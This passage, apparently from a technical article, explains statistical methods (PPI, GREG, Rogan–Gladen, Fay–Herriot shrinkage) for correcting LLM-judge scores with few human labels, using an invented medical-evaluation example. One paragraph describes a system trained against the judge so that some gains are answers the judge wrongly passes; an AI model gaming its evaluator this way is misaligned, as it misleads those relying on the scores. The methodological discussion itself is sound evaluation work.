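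Hofer and colleagues knew that PPI for an average was the statisticians' difference estimator, but much of the later work on PPI did not mention it. Mozer compared the formulas in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (March 2026). For an average, PPI and the difference estimator are identical term by term, and PPI++ is GREG, with the tuning parameter serving as the regression slope.

As in the example so far, survey statisticians treat only the choice of answers to label as random. PPI also treats the answers themselves as random draws from an unlimited supply, and its target is the average over that supply. This adds a term for the judge's sampling error, $\text{Var}(F)/N$, which is negligible with 2,000 answers. The standard error of the plain correction is 0.116 by the survey formula and 0.117 by the PPI formula. But the survey interval is for the pass rate of these 2,000 answers, while the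 PPI interval is for the pass rate on further questions from the same source.

Mozer also points out that the fields obtain their predictions differently. Survey statisticians usually fit a prediction model to the same labels they later use to correct it, and they have methods for handling the overlap. PPI assumes that the model was not fitted to those labels. An evaluator who rewrites the judge's instructions until it agrees with the 20 labels violates that assumption. The judge's errors will be smaller on those 20 answers than on the other 1,980, so the correction will be too small. Using some labels to tune the judge and the rest to correct it avoids the problem.

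The main guarantee in survey statistics is design consistency. Formally, it means that for every margin $\varepsilon>0$,

$$P\big(|\hat\theta_i-\theta_i|>\varepsilon\big)\to 0\quad\text{as } n_i\to\infty,$$

where the probability refers only to which outputs get labels. (Since a specialty with 2,000 answers cannot supply endless labels, the formal theory lets the population grow along with the sample.) Labels alone, the difference estimator and GREG are all design-consistent, whatever the judge is like. The judge's average is not, because its error stays the same however many labels the physicians add.

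Neither design consistency nor unbiasedness implies the other, though the two are easy to confuse. An estimate that always used one random label, however many were available, would be unbiased but would not improve with more labels. Adding $1/n_i$ to the sample mean would bias it, but the result would still converge on the true mean as the number of labels $n_i$ grew.

Design consistency means that the GREG estimate approaches the true value as the number of labels grows, even if the judge is bad. This is some help to an evaluator with thousands of labels. With only 20, it doesn't limit the error, and it doesn't ensure that GREG is more accurate than the labels alone or that a 95% interval contains the true value 95% of the time.

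### Fitting a slope to twenty labels

The estimator in *PPI++* is never worse than using labels alone if the evaluator knows the best slope, but in practice the slope has to be estimated from the same few labels. In rheumatology, the slope depends heavily on the four answers that the judge failed. If the judge had also failed one of the 11 good answers it passed, the slope would be 0.27 instead of 0.44. The standard error of the slope is about 0.27. Roughly 4% of samples would contain no answer that the judge failed, so the slope could not be computed.

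Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out the cost exactly. For normally distributed grades and an unlimited supply of judge scores, the variance of GREG relative to labels alone is

$$\frac{n}{n-1}-\frac{n-2}{n-1}\,\rho^2,$$

which is below 1 only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$ in absolute value. With 20 labels the threshold is 0.24. Pass/fail grades aren't normally distributed, so this is only a guide, but it suggests that fitting the slope costs rheumatology about half of its gain. The variance falls by 7% instead of 13%. And the correlation of 0.36 is an estimate from 20 labels too, with a standard error of about 0.2, so the true value could easily lie below the threshold.

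The reported standard error doesn't show any of this. Mani and colleagues proved that the usual formula, which treats the fitted slope as if it were known, gives a smaller standard error than labels alone whenever the fitted slope isn't exactly zero. The drop from 0.112 to 0.105 in rheumatology is weak evidence that the judge helped, because a useless judge would also have produced some drop. They also tested the method on protein data with a correlation of 0.81, far better than most judges achieve. The intervals from 20 labels contained the truth only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from labels alone.

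One remedy is *cross-fitting*. The evaluator splits the labels in half, fits a slope on each half and applies it to the other. The resulting estimate is unbiased, and its intervals cover about as well as those from labels alone, but each slope is fitted to only 10 labels. The threshold for normal data rises to 0.35, and the gain for rheumatology almost disappears.

Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, proposed shrinking the slope toward zero by adding a penalty to the denominator:

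$$\hat\lambda_\alpha=\frac{\widehat{\text{Cov}}(Y,F)}{\widehat{\text{Var}}(F)+\alpha}.$$

On a collection of scientific datasets, this version did as well as or better than using labels alone. They observed that earlier studies of PPI had mostly used more than 200 labels and hardly ever fewer than 50. Applications in industry can also use more than 20 labels. At Amazon, *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) used 100 labelled queries and 10,000 unlabelled ones to evaluate a search system.

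An evaluator with 40 specialties can do better by fitting one slope to all 800 labels and keeping a separate adjustment for each specialty. If the specialties are alike, the standard error of the slope falls from 0.27 to about 0.04. If they differ, the common slope will be somewhat wrong for each, but a moderate error adds little variance, because the extra variance is proportional to the square of the distance from the best slope. For example, a common slope of 0.6 would raise rheumatology's standard error only from 0.105 to 0.106. It would not bias the estimate, because the adjustment still compares rheumatology's labelled answers with all of rheumatology's answers.

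Kawano and colleagues pooled the slope this way to estimate a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task, with about 27 labels for each. They used earlier models' results on the same questions in place of a judge. The table shows the typical error over 100 repeated samples.

| Auxiliary | Correlation with the label | Labels alone | Difference estimator | GREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers of a mathematics model | 0.31 | 0.082 | 0.106 | 0.080 |
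| Answers of a small general model | 0.33 | 0.082 | 0.105 | 0.082 |
| Share of earlier models that were right | 0.61 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.074 |

With the two weak auxiliaries, the plain correction raised the error by more than a quarter. GREG reduced the slope to about a third, which avoided this increase but hardly lowered the error. The strong auxiliary lowered the error by only a tenth, although a correlation of 0.61 should lower it by a fifth. This is probably because part of the correlation reflects some task types being harder than others, which doesn't help to estimate accuracy within a type.

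The same problem occurred with an actual AI judge. Kawano and colleagues estimated average satisfaction in the 63 domains of the PRISM conversations, using a small OpenAI model as the judge. Its scores correlated 0.40 with participants' ratings, and using them in GREG lowered the error from 2.51 to 2.42 points on the 100-point scale. Adding facts about each conversation, such as response length, lowered it to 2.15. These facts cost almost nothing to collect, so an evaluator who already has a judge should probably try them before paying for a better one.

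### One correction for two groups

Pooling the slope across groups is safe, but pooling the correction isn't. Suppose an evaluator compares two groups of outputs and, to save labels, computes one average gap from all the labels together. Let $\mu_g$ be the true mean of group $g$ and $\delta_g$ the average of $y-f$ in that group, so that the judge's average is $\mu_g-\delta_g$. The shared correction estimates a weighted average $\bar\delta$ of the two gaps. The estimate for group $g$ then centres on $\mu_g-\delta_g+\bar\delta$, and the difference between the groups centres on

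$$(\mu_1-\mu_0)+(\delta_0-\delta_1).$$

The shared $\bar\delta$ cancels, leaving the true difference plus the difference in judge error. Mozer, who derives this for randomised trials, stresses that more labels do not reduce the bias. The labels do not affect the comparison at all, because adding the same number to both judge averages leaves their difference unchanged.

Suppose two AI systems both have a true pass rate of 60%, but the judge passes 85% of one system's answers and 70% of the other's. The true rates differ from the judge's by −25 and −10 percentage points. If the evaluator labels equal numbers of answers from each system and applies one shared correction, that correction is about −17.5 points, and the estimates are about 67.5% and 52.5%. The evaluator would report a 15-point lead even though the systems are equally good, and more labels would not remove this error as long as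 both systems get the same correction.

Correcting each system with its own labels removes the bias. But with 20 labels per system and standard errors like those in rheumatology, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.15, so the evaluator would learn little about which system is better. The shared correction gives a much more precise answer, but that precision comes entirely from the judge.

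Judges that favour their own outputs create this situation. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, cite two studies in which models rated their own outputs more highly than those of other models. If a company uses its own model to compare its system with a competitor's, the judge may score the company's system more leniently, and a shared correction leaves that whole advantage in the result. The same happens when a judge prefers long answers and one system writes longer ones.

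The judge can also change during an evaluation. Mozer notes that providers often update their models without notice, so one version may grade the labelled outputs and a later version the rest. Zheng and colleagues warned in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) that absolute scores were likely to shift with the judge model. If the new version of the medical judge passed 75% of the rheumatology answers instead of 85%, the old correction of −0.20 would give 0.55 instead of 0.65, even though the answers were the same. The physicians' labels remain valid, so the evaluator only has to run the new judge on all the answers, including the 20 labelled ones, and recompute the gap.

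Switching judges can change the results substantially. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, used language models to measure concepts in financial and political texts. Without trusted labels to correct the models' errors, the choice of model and prompt wording changed the size, and sometimes the sign, of the estimated relationships.

Correcting the judge's scores is harder when a system has been trained against the judge. Suppose a developer trains the medical system to produce answers that the judge passes, and its pass rate with the judge rises from 85% to 95%. Some of the new passes may be real improvements, and others may be answers that the judge wrongly passes. Applying the old correction of −0.20 would count all 10 points as improvement. Running the judge again does not help, because the answers are new. Physicians have to grade a random sample of answers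 from the trained system.

Even then, the judge becomes less useful as training succeeds. If it eventually passed every answer, its grades would all be the same, and the difference estimator would give the same estimate as the 20 labels alone. At that point, it would be worth trying a different judge that played no part in the training.

### Modelling the judge's mistakes

Instead of correcting the judge's average, the evaluator can model the two kinds of mistake behind it. Epidemiologists do this when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the judge passes a good answer and $q_0$ the chance that it fails a bad one. The share of answers it passes is then $p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$, and solving for the true pass rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after two authors who described it in 1978:

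$$\hat\theta^{\text{RG}}=\frac{\hat p-(1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1-(1-\hat q_0)}.$$

The rheumatology judge passed 11 of 12 good answers and 5 of 8 bad ones, so the denominator is 0.917 − 0.625 = 0.29 and the estimate is 0.77.

That is far from GREG's 0.62, even though both use the same data. Every method discussed so far starts from the physicians' 0.60 and adds some multiple of the 5-point gap between the judge's pass rate on all answers and its pass rate on the labelled ones. The two estimates differ because they use different multiples. Rogan–Gladen divides the gap by 0.29, which multiplies it by 3.4.

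| Method | Multiple of the gap | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 0.60 | 0.112 |
| GREG | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.105 |
| Difference estimator | 1 | 0.65 | 0.117 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.4 | 0.77 | about 0.26 |

The last standard error comes from a formula by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They proved that in large samples Rogan–Gladen is less precise than the difference estimator unless the judge is perfect. In simulations with 2,000 outputs and as few as 20 labels, Rogan–Gladen was also noticeably biased. When the judge was right 60% of the time on both good and bad answers, its intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

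Rogan–Gladen's weakness is that it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's two error rates, and ignores the direct evidence that 12 of 20 answers passed. Modelling the judge's mistakes isn't itself the problem. Chen and colleagues show that fitting the error rates and the pass rate jointly, by maximum likelihood, is as precise in large samples as GREG with the best slope. In rheumatology, the joint fit again gives 0.62.

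They also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two AI models. They used three pairs of models with 414 to 494 comparisons each, treated a random 10% of the votes as labels, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the rest. Over 1,000 random splits, the intervals from uncorrected judge scores in several cases never contained the true win rate. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide on average, compared with 0.35 to 0.44 for the plain correction and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. The comparison doesn't include a method that uses only the labels. An ordinary interval from the 41 to 49 labeled votes would be about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so it isn't clear that the judges helped at all.

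Error rates may, however, transfer to a new system better than an average gap does. The gap depends on how many answers are good, so it changes when a system improves, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. An evaluator with no labels for a new system might therefore borrow $q_0$ and $q_1$ from an old one. But this assumes the new system's mistakes are as easy to spot as the old one's, and a better system's remaining mistakes may well be subtler. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) relaxes the assumption somewhat by letting the judge's error rates differ between groups of outputs.

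### How many labels a judge can save

Since the best slope multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, using a judge is equivalent to having $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many labels. To halve the number of labels, $\rho^2$ has to reach one half. Dorner and colleagues proved that it can't exceed one half when the judge is no better at its job than the evaluated system is at its own. More precisely, let $b$ be the system's true pass rate and $A$ the share of outputs on which judge and label agree. If

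$$0.5\le A\le b,\qquad\text{then}\qquad \rho^2\le\tfrac12,$$

and no unbiased method can make the labels worth more than twice their number, however many outputs the judge grades.

For example, suppose a system passes 90% of the time, and the judge catches every failure but also rejects an equal number of good answers. The judge is right on 90% of outputs, but half of its rejections are false alarms. Here $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and each label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. Other judges with 90% agreement do worse. A judge that passed everything would also agree 90% of the time, but it wouldn't reduce the number of labels needed.

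The proof assumes that labels and verdicts are pass/fail, that the outputs to be labeled are drawn uniformly at random, and that the estimator is unbiased and does not model how the grades depend on the question. Dorner and colleagues show that no such estimator has a lower variance than GREG with the best slope, so the limit applies to all of them. For judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, they prove a similar limit only for PPI++.

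The condition $A\le b$ is the most open to dispute. It assumes that judging an answer is roughly as hard as producing one, which is reasonable when the judge has to solve the same multiple-choice question, but less so when the judge can check a proof, run code or consult a reference answer that the system never saw. Dorner and colleagues accept that the judge can save more labels in such cases, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge, or when a strong model judges a much weaker one. They also give a more general limit. If the judge makes $\epsilon$ times as many mistakes as the system, with $\epsilon\le1$, the labels are worth at most $2/\epsilon$ times their number.

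The basic theorem doesn't cover cases like rheumatology, where the judge is more accurate than the system. The judge agrees with physicians on 70% of answers and the system passes about 60%, so the judge makes about three quarters as many mistakes. The general limit on the savings factor is 2.7 here, but the actual factor is 1.15. A limit this loose is little help in predicting how much a particular judge will save, so the evaluator has to estimate the correlation.

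The measured savings were also modest. Dorner and colleagues computed the best possible factor on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, where experts and GPT-4 compared chatbots' answers. With pass/fail verdicts, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model, and on MMLU it was often much lower. When the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave probabilities instead, the factor rose and slightly exceeded 2 for a model about 5 points less accurate than the judge. These models are now old, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the system it grades, not on how good either is, so a better judge helps only if judges improve faster than the systems they grade.

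Mani and colleagues observe that the limit assumes the best slope is known exactly. Estimating the slope from few labels adds error, which can push the factor below 1. The theorem doesn't cover stratified samples, but Dorner and colleagues found that adding a judge to a stratified sample also seldom more than doubled the value of the labels.

The evaluator can also average the verdicts of several judges. Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging improves accuracy less than it would if their mistakes were independent. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points to evidence that a large panel may amount to only a few independent votes. A panel can still raise the correlation somewhat. The same theory applies, so the evaluator can use the panel's average verdict as $f$ and see whether $\rho$ goes up.

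The limit applies only to unbiased estimators, so a biased one might do better. An estimate for rheumatology that also used the labels from the other 39 specialties would generally be biased.

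## Borrowing information from other domains

The other 39 specialties have a total of 780 labels, which so far have affected the rheumatology estimate only through a shared slope. If physicians tend to pass more answers in the specialties where the judge does, we can also use all 40 specialties to predict roughly what share of answers physicians would pass in a specialty where the judge passes 85%. In 1979 Robert Fay and Roger Herriot of the US Census Bureau, who wanted to estimate incomes in small places, published the standard method for combining such a prediction with a domain's own data.

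### The Fay–Herriot model

The model has two parts. The *sampling model* describes the noise in each specialty's direct estimate $z_i$:

$$z_i=\theta_i+e_i,\qquad e_i\sim N(0,d_i).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the true pass rate and $d_i$ is the sampling variance. The direct estimate can be the physicians' pass rate or, better, the GREG estimate, which already uses the judge to reduce noise. The error $e_i$ is only approximately normal, and with 20 pass/fail labels the approximation is rough.

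The *linking model* describes how the true pass rates relate to something known for every specialty, such as the judge's average $\bar f_i$:

$$\theta_i=\beta_0+\beta_1\bar f_i+v_i,\qquad v_i\sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

The first two terms form a straight line that is the same for all 40 specialties. The last term is the distance between a specialty's true pass rate and the line, and $\sigma$ is the typical size of that distance. The evaluator could add other predictors, such as the average length of the answers, but 40 specialties are enough to estimate the effects of only a few.

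Rheumatology now has two candidate estimates, its direct estimate $z_i$ and the line's prediction $m_i$. The weighted average $\gamma z_i+(1-\gamma)m_i$ misses the truth by $\gamma e_i-(1-\gamma)v_i$. If $e_i$ and $v_i$ are independent, its mean squared error is

$$\gamma^2d_i+(1-\gamma)^2\sigma^2,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight:

$$\gamma_i=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+d_i}.$$

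A specialty's own labels therefore count for more when they are precise, or when specialties tend to stray far from the line.

In the invented data, the GREG estimate for rheumatology is 0.622 and its variance is 0.0110. Suppose the line predicts 0.74 for a specialty where the judge passes 85%, and that $\sigma$ is 0.06. Then

$$\gamma=\frac{0.0036}{0.0036+0.0110}\approx0.25,$$

and the shrunken estimate is 0.25 × 0.622 + 0.75 × 0.74 ≈ 0.71.

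With the best weight, the mean squared error simplifies to $\gamma_id_i$. Its square root is 0.052, half the GREG estimate's standard error of 0.105. To match that with GREG, the physicians would need about 80 rheumatology labels instead of 20. But 0.052 is an average over specialties that scatter around the line as the model assumes, and the error can be much larger for a specialty far from the line.

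### Estimating the two variances

The weight depends on $\sigma^2$ and $d_i$, and the evaluator has to estimate both.

To estimate $\sigma^2$, the evaluator measures how widely the 40 direct estimates scatter around the line. The variance of that scatter should be about $\sigma^2+d$ because it includes sampling noise, so subtracting the average $d$ leaves an estimate of $\sigma^2$. In the example, the total variance would be about 0.0146, of which noise accounts for 0.0110. With 40 specialties, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.0033, nearly as large as $\sigma^2$ itself. In roughly one draw out of seven, the direct estimates would scatter no more than expected from noise alone. The usual estimator would then set $\sigma^2$ to zero, which makes $\gamma$ zero too, and every specialty would get a *synthetic estimate*, one that comes entirely from the line.

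Averaged over specialties, this mistake raises the typical error only from 0.052 to 0.060. It matters more to someone who paid for rheumatology labels to find out whether rheumatology is different, because those labels would hardly affect the estimate. Kawano and colleagues avoid the all-or-nothing outcome by fitting a Bayesian version of the model, which averages over the plausible values of $\sigma^2$.

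The standard formulas also treat the sampling variances as known, which *Comparison of unit level and area level small area estimators* (Hidiroglou and You, 2016) calls "a very strong assumption". For example, an evaluator who shrinks the physicians' plain pass rates might estimate each specialty's variance from its own 20 labels.

| Answers passed | Estimated variance | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 0.0120 | 0.23 |
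| 19 of 20 | 0.0024 | 0.60 |
| 20 of 20 | 0 | 1 |

The model would not adjust a perfect score, although a perfect score on 20 answers is often partly due to luck. Survey agencies therefore smooth the variances before using them. The physicians could do this roughly by computing every specialty's variance from the pass rate over all 800 labels.

### Design consistency with many labels and with few

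As labels accumulate in a specialty, $d_i$ falls toward zero and $\gamma_i$ rises toward one. The shrunken estimate then approaches the direct estimate, which approaches the true value. Shrinkage therefore preserves design consistency even when the linking model is badly wrong, as long as the estimated $\sigma^2$ stays above zero. It can't correct for a biased sample, though, because the shrunken estimate would approach the same wrong number as the direct estimate.

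In rheumatology this convergence is slow. The physicians would have to grade about 60 answers before the specialty's own data got half the weight, and more than 400 before it got nine tenths. With 20 labels, the line gets three quarters of the weight. If rheumatology's true pass rate differs from the line's prediction, the estimate is therefore biased toward that prediction by three quarters of the difference.

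GREG and the Fay–Herriot estimate are both design-consistent, so an evaluator can't use that property to choose between them. With 20 labels, GREG is nearly unbiased but noisy, while the Fay–Herriot estimate varies less but depends mostly on the regression line.

### Modelling individual outputs

The Fay–Herriot model is an *area-level* model, because it works with one summary per domain. In 1988 Battese, Harter and Fuller proposed a *unit-level* model, which works with individual observations, to estimate the area planted with corn and soybeans in Iowa counties. They had satellite images of all the land and interviews with farmers about a small sample of it, much as an AI evaluator has a judge's grades for every output and labels for a few.

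Applied to the medical answers, their model is

$$y_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_1f_{ij}+v_i+u_{ij},$$

where $v_i$ is an effect shared by all answers in specialty $i$, with variance $\sigma_v^2$, and $u_{ij}$ is specific to one answer, with variance $\sigma_u^2$. The estimate for the specialty is

$$\hat\theta_i=\beta_0+\beta_1\bar f_i+r_i\big(\bar y_{S_i}-\beta_0-\beta_1\bar f_{S_i}\big),\qquad r_i=\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_u^2/n_i}.$$

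The estimate starts from the line's prediction and moves up or down by a fraction $r_i$ of the difference between how good the labelled answers were and how good the line predicts them to be. This fraction plays the same role as $\gamma_i$.

A unit-level model has one clear advantage. All 800 labels help to estimate a single $\sigma_u^2$, so the evaluator doesn't need 40 separate variances from 20 labels each. Acero, Morales and Molina (2026), in *Pseudo Empirical Best Prediction of Multiple Characteristics in Small Areas*, observe that the Fay–Herriot model is likely to be less efficient, especially when there are not many domains. (The equations above suit continuous grades. For pass/fail labels, statisticians can use a binomial version.)

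The disadvantage is that $\bar y_{S_i}$ and $\bar f_{S_i}$ are simple averages, so they ignore how likely each answer was to be labeled. This is harmless when every answer in a specialty had the same chance, as in the physicians' original design. In the earlier variation with unequal chances, the physicians passed 3 of 10 answers that the judge had failed and 7 of 10 that it had passed. The raw pass rate was 0.50, but weighting to account for the unequal chances gave 0.64.

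Suppose they kept labelling half and half like this in every specialty, with the same pass rates in rheumatology. As $r_i$ approached one, the unit-level estimate for rheumatology would approach

$$0.50+\beta_1(0.85-0.50).$$

If the common slope $\beta_1$ equaled rheumatology's own slope of 0.40, this would be 0.64, which is correct. If the slope over all specialties were 0.60, it would be 0.71, and more labels would not correct it. The model is no longer design-consistent, even though it includes the judge's verdict, which determined the selection.

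In 2002, You and Rao fixed this by adding the sampling weights to the unit-level model. Their estimate uses weighted averages, so each answer that the judge passed counts 170 times and each that it failed counts 30 times. The weighted average of the labels is 0.64. The weighted average of the judge's verdicts is 0.85, the same as in the whole specialty, so the common slope no longer adjusts the estimate once $r_i$ is close to one. You and Rao also changed $r_i$, replacing $1/n_i$ with the sum of the squared weights, where the weights are first scaled to add up to one. In this example the sum is 0.0745 instead of 0.05, so the 20 unequally weighted labels count as about 13. Unless a few large weights dominate, the sum goes to zero as labels accumulate, and the estimate converges on the truth.

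Hidiroglou and You note that the weighted version is slightly less efficient when the model is right but more robust when it is wrong. In their simulations, which included wrong models and selection related to the outcome, it performed best of all the unit-level and area-level estimators they compared. *Unit Level Modeling of Survey Data for Small Area Estimation* (2019) reviews another remedy, which is to add some function of each unit's selection probability to the regression as a predictor. This can work well, but the evaluator has to choose the right function.

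The two kinds of model can also give the same estimate. Acero and colleagues explain that if the evaluator adjusts the weights so that each specialty's labelled answers reproduce the judge's known average, the weighted unit-level estimate becomes a Fay–Herriot estimate whose sampling variances all depend on one shared parameter. This avoids much of the difficulty of estimating variances from 20 labels.

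### An early test on language models

Fogliato and colleagues tested shrinkage in 2024 on a dozen multiple-choice test sets and four small language models, including Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. They divided each test set into topics or clusters of similar questions, sampled questions in proportion to the size of each group, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. They treated a model's accuracy on all the available questions as the truth. For the regression, they used a flexible machine-learning method instead of fitting a straight line. Its predictors included the text of the topic, the model's stated confidence and which model was answering. They then combined the direct estimate with the regression's prediction, using the Fay–Herriot formula to set the weights. Statisticians call this approach *empirical Bayes*, because the data determine how strongly to shrink.

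On average, the combined estimates had a mean squared error 30% lower than the direct estimates and 20% lower than the regression alone. The direct estimates did well in large groups and the regression in small ones, and the combination stayed close to whichever was better.

Fogliato and colleagues also removed groups of predictors one at a time. Removing the models' identities and confidence scores reduced accuracy most, while the topic descriptions contributed little. The regression had mostly learned how good each model was overall, so the method effectively pulled each topic toward a general level for the model. This helps when a model does about equally well on many topics, but it doesn't help much in finding a topic where the model is unexpectedly weak.

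They ran a smaller comparison on tasks where models write their own answers. Shrinkage cut the mean squared error by more than half on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, and by about a fifth on TriviaQA, a quiz. On the free-answer tasks of BIG-bench, a large and varied collection, it lost:

| Estimator | Mean squared error on BIG-bench |
|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 0.0010 |
| Regression alone | 0.0195 |
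| Shrinkage | 0.0016 |

The direct estimates were already precise and the regression was very poor, but the weights should have accounted for this. If $\sigma^2$ was about as large as the regression's error, $\gamma$ should have been about 0.95, and shrinkage should have done slightly better than the direct estimates. One possible cause is that the method uses a single $\sigma^2$ for every task. A few tasks may have been so far from the regression's predictions that even a small pull toward them added more error than it removed.

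### The phi-4 study

Kawano and colleagues' study of 34 task types shows more clearly where the gains come from, because they added the components one at a time. They evaluated Microsoft's phi-4 on a population of 9,324 questions from five public test sets, using 932 labels per sample. Because they already knew phi-4's result on every question, they could compute the exact error of each estimate.

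Their best method combines three ideas. It starts from GREG estimates instead of raw pass rates, a combination that survey statisticians had already studied in *Smoothed Model-Assisted Small Area Estimation* (2022). It shrinks each estimate toward a line in the auxiliary's domain average. And it uses a *taxonomy*, a grouping of the domains, by splitting the distance from the line into two parts:

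$$\theta_i=\beta_0+\beta_1\bar f_i+v^{(1)}_{g(i)}+v^{(2)}_i.$$

The term $v^{(1)}_{g(i)}$ is common to all task types in test set $g(i)$, and $v^{(2)}_i$ is specific to task type $i$. The estimate for a task type therefore borrows more information from task types in the same test set than from others. In the medical example, rheumatology might share a term with cardiology and other branches of internal medicine. The data determine the variance of each term, so a grouping that explains nothing should have little effect.

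The table shows the typical error after each step, for the three auxiliaries described earlier.

| Method | Mathematics model's answers | Small general model's answers | Share of earlier models that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| Shrink toward the overall mean | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Start from GREG estimates instead | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.072 |
| Shrink toward a line in the auxiliary | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.061 |
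| Add the taxonomy | 0.072 | 0.070 | 0.059 |

With the strongest auxiliary, GREG alone had an error of 0.074, and the full method lowered it to 0.059. Kawano and colleagues got a similar error, 0.056, using only labels but twice as many of them. The full method reduced the error by 27% when they labelled a tenth of the questions, but by only 18% when they labelled three tenths.

Most of the benefit comes from having a good predictor of which domains are hard. Pooling by itself, in the second row, lowered the error by only 2%. Task types differ widely in difficulty, so without a predictor $\sigma^2$ is large, $\gamma$ is close to one, and pooling hardly changes the estimates. The physicians would also gain less from pooling if they ignored the judge. Suppose the specialties' true pass rates vary around their overall mean with a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 0.06 around the line.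 Then $\gamma$ would be 0.67 instead of 0.25, and the typical error would be 0.086 instead of 0.052.

Some features of the study make its results look better than a typical evaluator can expect. The strongest auxiliary came from about 2,200 earlier models' answers to the same questions, and nobody has such a record for a hospital's conversations. The error figures also leave out any task type whose sampled labels all agreed, because its estimated variance was zero. On average, this excluded fewer than one of the 34 types per sample, but the model's weights are least reliable in those cases.

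### Two judges with the same accuracy

The two weaker auxiliaries in the phi-4 study predicted about equally well whether phi-4 would get a particular question right, but they differed greatly in how well they predicted its performance on whole task types. Shrinking toward a linear function of the mathematics model's averages lowered the error by about 4%, compared with about 10% for the general model's averages. The mathematics model does well on mathematics and poorly on following instructions, so its averages reflect its own specialisation as much as the difficulty of the tasks. The taxonomy recovered part of the loss, because the mathematics model's strengths and weaknesses largely follow the division into test sets.

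Kawano and colleagues expect the same to be true of AI judges. To see why, suppose two judges each disagree with physicians on 20% of the answers in every specialty. The first judge's mistakes are all false passes, so its average is 20 points too high in every specialty. The second judge makes only false passes in half of the specialties and only false fails in the other half, so its averages are 20 points too high in the first half and 20 points too low in the second.

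The first judge is ideal for shrinkage, because the intercept $\beta_0$ absorbs the 20 points and every specialty then lies exactly on the line. The second judge looks better in an overall comparison because its average over all specialties is about right, but no straight line can correct its averages for individual specialties. As a result, $\sigma$ would be large and the model would rely mainly on each specialty's own labels.

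A judge's scores can also match average ratings for domains much more closely than they match ratings of individual outputs. In the PRISM conversations, the correlation between the judge's scores and participants' ratings was 0.40 for single responses and 0.93 when both were averaged within each of the 63 domains. A typical domain contains more than 1,000 responses, so much of the individual disagreement averages out.

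With about 108 labels per domain, shrinkage with this judge lowered the error from GREG's 2.42 points to 2.25, and adding the taxonomy lowered it to 1.94. Shrinkage did best, at 1.53, when it also used facts about the conversations, such as response length. Adding the taxonomy to that version raised the error to 1.72. Because adding structure doesn't always help, an evaluator needs a way to choose among the versions without knowing the true values.

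### Shrinking toward the judge's own average

Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, do without the regression line. They pull each domain's PPI++ estimate directly toward the judge's average for that domain:

$$\hat\theta_i=c_iz_i+(1-c_i)\bar f_i,\qquad c_i=\frac{\omega}{\omega+d_i}.$$

The weight has the Fay–Herriot form, with $\omega$ in place of $\sigma^2$. Li and Ignatiadis choose the $\omega$ that minimises an estimate of the average squared error over all domains, without assuming that anything is normally distributed.

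It may seem impossible to estimate that error without knowing the truth. When the judge's average is a fixed number, the expected squared error in one domain is

$$c_i^2d_i+(1-c_i)^2(\bar f_i-\theta_i)^2.$$

Only the judge's squared bias, $(\bar f_i-\theta_i)^2$, is unknown. The squared distance between the two estimates, $(z_i-\bar f_i)^2$, is on average equal to that squared bias plus $d_i$. Subtracting $d_i$ therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the squared bias, and substituting it yields

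$$(2c_i-1)d_i+(1-c_i)^2(z_i-\bar f_i)^2.$$

In rheumatology the two estimates are 0.622 and 0.85, so the judge's squared bias comes out at about 0.052 − 0.011 = 0.041. A figure from one specialty is very noisy, but averaging over many domains makes it useful. (The full formula has another term for cases where the judge's average is itself a noisy estimate.)

Li and Ignatiadis prove that as the number of domains grows, the method's average error becomes no larger than that of PPI++ or of the judge's averages, whichever is smaller. They tested it on Amazon food reviews, estimating the average star rating of 200 products after hiding 80% of the ratings. A language model, either in its original form or after training on reviews of other products, predicted each rating from the review's text. They also estimated the share of spiral galaxies in each of 122 groups, with an image classifier as the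 judge. The table gives typical errors, measured as root mean squared error.

| Estimator | Reviews, original model (stars) | Reviews, trained model (stars) | Galaxies (share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.156 | 0.156 | 0.046 |
| Judge's average | 0.203 | 0.063 | 0.085 |
| PPI++ | 0.103 | 0.079 | 0.032 |
| Adaptive shrinkage | 0.092 | 0.057 | 0.030 |

The method relied heavily on the trained model and much less on the original one, with no prior information about which was better. However, the guarantee applies only to the average over domains. Estimates were worse than those from a product's own labels for about 19% of products with the trained model and 29% with the original. The method also gives no intervals, which Li and Ignatiadis leave for later work.

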